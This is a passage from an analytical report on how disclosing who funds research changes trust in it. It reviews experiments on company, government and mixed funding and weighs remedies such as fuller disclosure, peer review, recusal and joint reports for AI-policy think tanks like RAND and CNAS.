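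The results may conflict because the American doctors knew their study was about funding disclosures, while the Dutch and French doctors didn't. People who have just been reminded about funding probably pay more attention to it. The studies also differ in country, specialty and the text the doctors read, so this is only a plausible explanation. If it is right, officials may overlook an acknowledgment at the back of a RAND report for years, then give it a lot of weight once a reporter or a senator draws attention to the funder.

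### Company, government and mixed money

In another experiment, reported in *Values and Credibility in Science Communication*, Michaud and Turri (2018) compared private, government and mixed funding. They asked Americans recruited online to read about a laboratory investigating air pollution from traffic. Depending on the version, the laboratory's money came from the federal government, a corporation called Fuel Inc., or both, and it recommended either major changes to roads and other traffic infrastructure or no changes. The table gives the average credibility rating, from 1 to 6, that 202 readers gave the laboratory's scientists.

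| Funder | No changes recommended | Major changes recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 3.71 | 4.46 |
| Government and Fuel Inc. | 3.37 | 4.47 |
| Fuel Inc. | 2.91 | 3.94 |

Readers trusted the scientists least when Fuel Inc. was the only funder. When the laboratory recommended changes, adding government money eliminated this loss of trust. When the laboratory recommended no changes, trust under mixed funding fell between the levels for the other two funding arrangements, but the sample was too small to show whether it differed from either.

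The recommendation affected trust more than the funder did. Readers may have found it strange to recommend nothing in response to high pollution. They also gave the company-funded scientists no clear extra credit for recommending changes that a fuel company would presumably dislike. A think tank with AI company money therefore shouldn't assume that criticizing the industry will restore its reputation, although 202 people are too few to rule out a small benefit.

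John Besley, who studies public opinion about science at Michigan State University, found less encouraging results for mixed partnerships. He asked adults to judge 15 research partnerships involving different combinations of a university, a government agency, a nongovernmental organization and a large food company, according to HealthDay's *Americans skeptical of corporate-backed health research* (2017). He concluded that people struggle to see research on health risks as legitimate "if done with a corporate partner."

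None of these experiments compared a philanthropic foundation, a company and a government as the funder of the same study. The closest evidence is a SciPinion poll of experts, *Funding Bias in Scientific Research*, in which 63% placed high trust in government-funded research, 48% in research funded by nongovernmental organizations and 20% in research funded by industry. The poll is undated, and it is weak evidence because the experts rated general categories, not actual research. They might also place a foundation created by a technology billionaire somewhere between nongovernmental organizations and industry.

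### Effective altruist and AI company funding

The experiments also didn't test whether officials believe research on AI risk less when they learn that Open Philanthropy, an AI company or an effective altruist donor paid for it. We can guess from studies of drug companies, but Open Philanthropy doesn't sell AI models the way those companies sell drugs, and many officials have probably never heard of it. Some officials may think a foundation is more neutral than a company, while others may trust a funder with a cause even less.

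General surveys of trust in scientists don't help much with this question. Chicago Booth's *Scholars' Conflicts of Interest Matter* reports a Pew survey from October 2024 in which about three quarters of Americans were confident that scientists act in the public's best interests, slightly more than the year before but 10 percentage points below the level before the pandemic. A person can trust scientists in general and still distrust a think tank, especially one whose researchers include lawyers and former officials. It also isn't clear that congressional aides share the public's opinions.

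How officials react to learning who funded a report will probably depend on their party. Kimin Eom, who studies trust in science, told ANU Reporter (2024) that when politics is involved, trust in research funded by a particular company is likely to become polarized. David Sacks and Ted Cruz have attacked effective altruist money from the right, so a Republican aide may now trust a report less because of a tie to that money, while a Democratic aide would ignore it. Averaged across both parties, the effect could look small.

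Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by giving aides the same summary of a study on AI and biological weapons and randomly assigning each one of four funding statements, naming the US Army, Coefficient Giving, an AI company or no funder. With about 175 people reading each version, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two versions. The total of 700 is about as many people as Doberstein surveyed in Canada. Testing Democrats and Republicans separately would take roughly twice as many.

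### Why disclosure lowers trust in good work

Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, surveyed economists and 1,500 American adults. Participants read about the findings of nine studies, seven of them in economics, and rated how much they believed each one. They then learned of something that might have influenced the author, such as a consulting fee, and said how it changed their trust.

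Trust in the economics studies fell by 34% among the public, 29% among ordinary economists and 25% among members of leading research networks. Barrios and colleagues had told everyone at the start that all the articles were high-quality and came from respected peer-reviewed journals.

The exact percentages depend on the researchers' decision to count "somewhat" less trust as a 20% fall and "seriously" less as a 50% fall. Participants also knew the survey was about conflicts of interest, and the second question invited them to change their minds. The comparisons between kinds of conflict are probably more reliable than the overall percentage.

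To see why good work suffers, suppose a reader would value a conflicted paper less than an otherwise identical paper without a conflict, by a fraction *d*. She also expects a share *p* of all papers to have a conflict. Before she sees a disclosure, she trusts the paper as if it were an average one, at 1 − *pd* of full value. Once she learns of a conflict, she lowers this to 1 − *d*:

fall in trust = 1 − (1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *pd*)

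Barrios and colleagues use a more elaborate model, but this simple one gives similar results. They found possible conflicts in 39% of the papers in a leading economics journal, and estimated that readers value a conflicted paper 39% less (the two figures match by coincidence). Setting both *p* and *d* to 0.39 gives a fall of 28%, the same as the average across their survey.

The formula leaves out the quality of the particular paper because the reader can't observe whether the funding affected this author's judgment. If a foundation pays for ten reports and three are slanted, all ten carry the same disclosure, and the reader discounts them equally. She trusts the seven sound reports too little and may still trust the three slanted ones too much.

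A fairer reader would consider how much freedom the researchers had to get the answer their funder wanted. Barrios and colleagues found in a collection of medical reviews that industry sponsorship raised the odds of a significant result by a factor of 22 in observational studies, but the difference was much smaller in randomized trials. By that logic, an official who worries about RAND's funders should be more cautious about its 2025 paper on biological weapons, in which experts argued from examples, than about its 2024 experiment, which had a comparison group.

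An official's own loyalties can also affect whom she believes. When an author had received $1 million in consulting fees from a trading firm, trust in a paper on trading fell by 36% among economists who study industries but only 15% among those who study finance. The finance specialists may have known that the risk of bias was small. But the industry specialists discounted an expert witness in their own field less than the finance specialists did, so each group was more lenient toward its own colleagues. Officials who came to government from CSET or RAND could easily be lenient toward their former colleagues in the same way.

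### Disclosure and control at RAND

RAND's rules are unusually detailed, so they are a good test of what the usual remedies can do. Its *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis*, first issued in 1997 and last revised in 2022, has six headings: engagement, inclusion, relevance, rigor, transparency and legitimacy. Staff use the standards when they start a project, while they work on it, and when they review the finished product.

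RAND's standards of relevance, rigor and legitimacy are close to Cash's salience, credibility and legitimacy. But RAND defines legitimacy mainly as conducting research ethically, fairly and independently, while Cash and colleagues let the audience judge it. By their definition, RAND could follow all its own rules and still lack legitimacy with an official who distrusts the funder.

RAND discloses who paid for its published research, and its *Research Integrity* lists this alongside staff training, project screening and compulsory disclosure of conflicts of interest. Knowing the funder lets readers adjust their trust and lets critics compare the funder's grants with the reports that follow. But a think tank that names its donor may be trusted less than one that doesn't, as company-funded trials were in Kesselheim's study.

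More informative disclosure would probably remedy this. People seem to care a lot about who controls the text. In the survey by Barrios and colleagues, trust fell by 52% when a company that supplied the data kept the right to review the results, but rose by 12% when the company had waived that right. Similarly, in an experiment by Michaud and Turri, readers gave scientists who could publish freely an average credibility rating of 4.57, compared with 4.07 for scientists who needed the government's permission.

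A think tank should therefore state who could see a draft, who could ask for changes and who could stop publication. RAND tells readers of *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* that the findings don't necessarily reflect the preferences of RAND's donors. If no donor saw the report before publication, saying so would be more useful. CNAS already requires funders to accept its control over content, so it could print that condition in each report.

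### Changing who pays

A second remedy is to have several funders, so that losing one wouldn't threaten the organization. RAND has hundreds, but an individual AI project may still depend on one foundation. Dividing the same money among more donors also may not restore much trust. In the survey by Barrios and colleagues, trust fell by 37% for a consulting fee of $10,000 and by 44% for one of $1 million. If the amount matters that little, cutting a donor's share from 90% to 30% might not help much.

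Whether the funders want different things probably matters more. Eom suggests that companies, universities and governments jointly fund and manage research, and government money helped in one of the two cases in Michaud and Turri's experiment. Two foundations that share a concern about catastrophic AI risk wouldn't provide the same check.

Unrestricted grants are a third remedy, because researchers can spend them on whatever questions they choose. RAND acknowledges that requests from clients and grantmakers largely determine its topics. Unrestricted grants, such as Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND, weaken that influence, though the funder still chooses the recipient.

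Barrios and colleagues didn't test unrestricted grants, but they found that participants' trust fell by 34% for authors with research grants and by 40% for authors with consulting fees. This small difference suggests that readers won't give an organization much credit for a generous grant agreement. They might give more if the organization explained what the agreement prevents the funder from doing.

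### Reviewers, recusal and opponents

Outside peer review checks the quality of the work directly. At the National Academies, independent experts review every draft, and one or two outsiders then judge whether the authors have addressed the comments. RTI Press, the publisher of a large American research institute, requires at least two reviews from people inside and outside the institute, but only one for a policy brief. Officials are more likely to read the brief than the full report, so a think tank may be giving the least scrutiny to the publications that most need it.

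Review probably improves reports, but it doesn't remove suspicion. Trust in the economics papers fell by about 30% even though participants knew that every article had passed peer review. The survey had no unreviewed papers for comparison, so trust might have fallen further without peer review. Reviewers may also check whether the conclusions follow from the data without asking why the researchers chose their question.

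Recusal keeps people out of decisions that their conflicts of interest could affect. RTI Press tells reviewers to decline if they have a clear financial, intellectual or institutional conflict. RAND screens projects for conflicts and has a separate procedure, last updated in July 2026, for researchers on federally funded health projects. That procedure, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Public Health Service-Funded Research*, implements a federal regulation that doesn't apply to foundation grants for AI work. Those grants are still subject to RAND's general policy on conflicts.

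Recusal works best when only a few people have a conflict of interest. A RAND researcher who owns shares in an AI company can leave a project on AI regulation to a colleague. But if a foundation pays for the whole center, every colleague has the same conflict. Outside reviewers may not help either, because many of those qualified to review a report on catastrophic AI risk have taken money from the same few donors. None of the experiments here tested whether readers trust a report more when they learn that somebody stepped aside.

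The last remedy is a joint report by organizations whose funders disagree. Suppose CNAS and a think tank supported by chip companies jointly estimated the number of AI chips smuggled into China. Before collecting data, they could agree on which sales records to count, how to treat listings that might be fake, and what evidence would make each revise its estimate. They could then publish one figure if they agreed, or two figures and the reason for the difference if they didn't.

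A joint report would be slow and expensive, and the two sides might agree only on statements too vague to use. They could also share an interest that the official doesn't, such as a larger budget for research on chips. No one has directly tested whether officials would believe such a report more. But one advantage over the other remedies is that an official who distrusts CNAS's donors wouldn't have to rely on CNAS alone for any claim that the chip companies' think tank had also checked and accepted.
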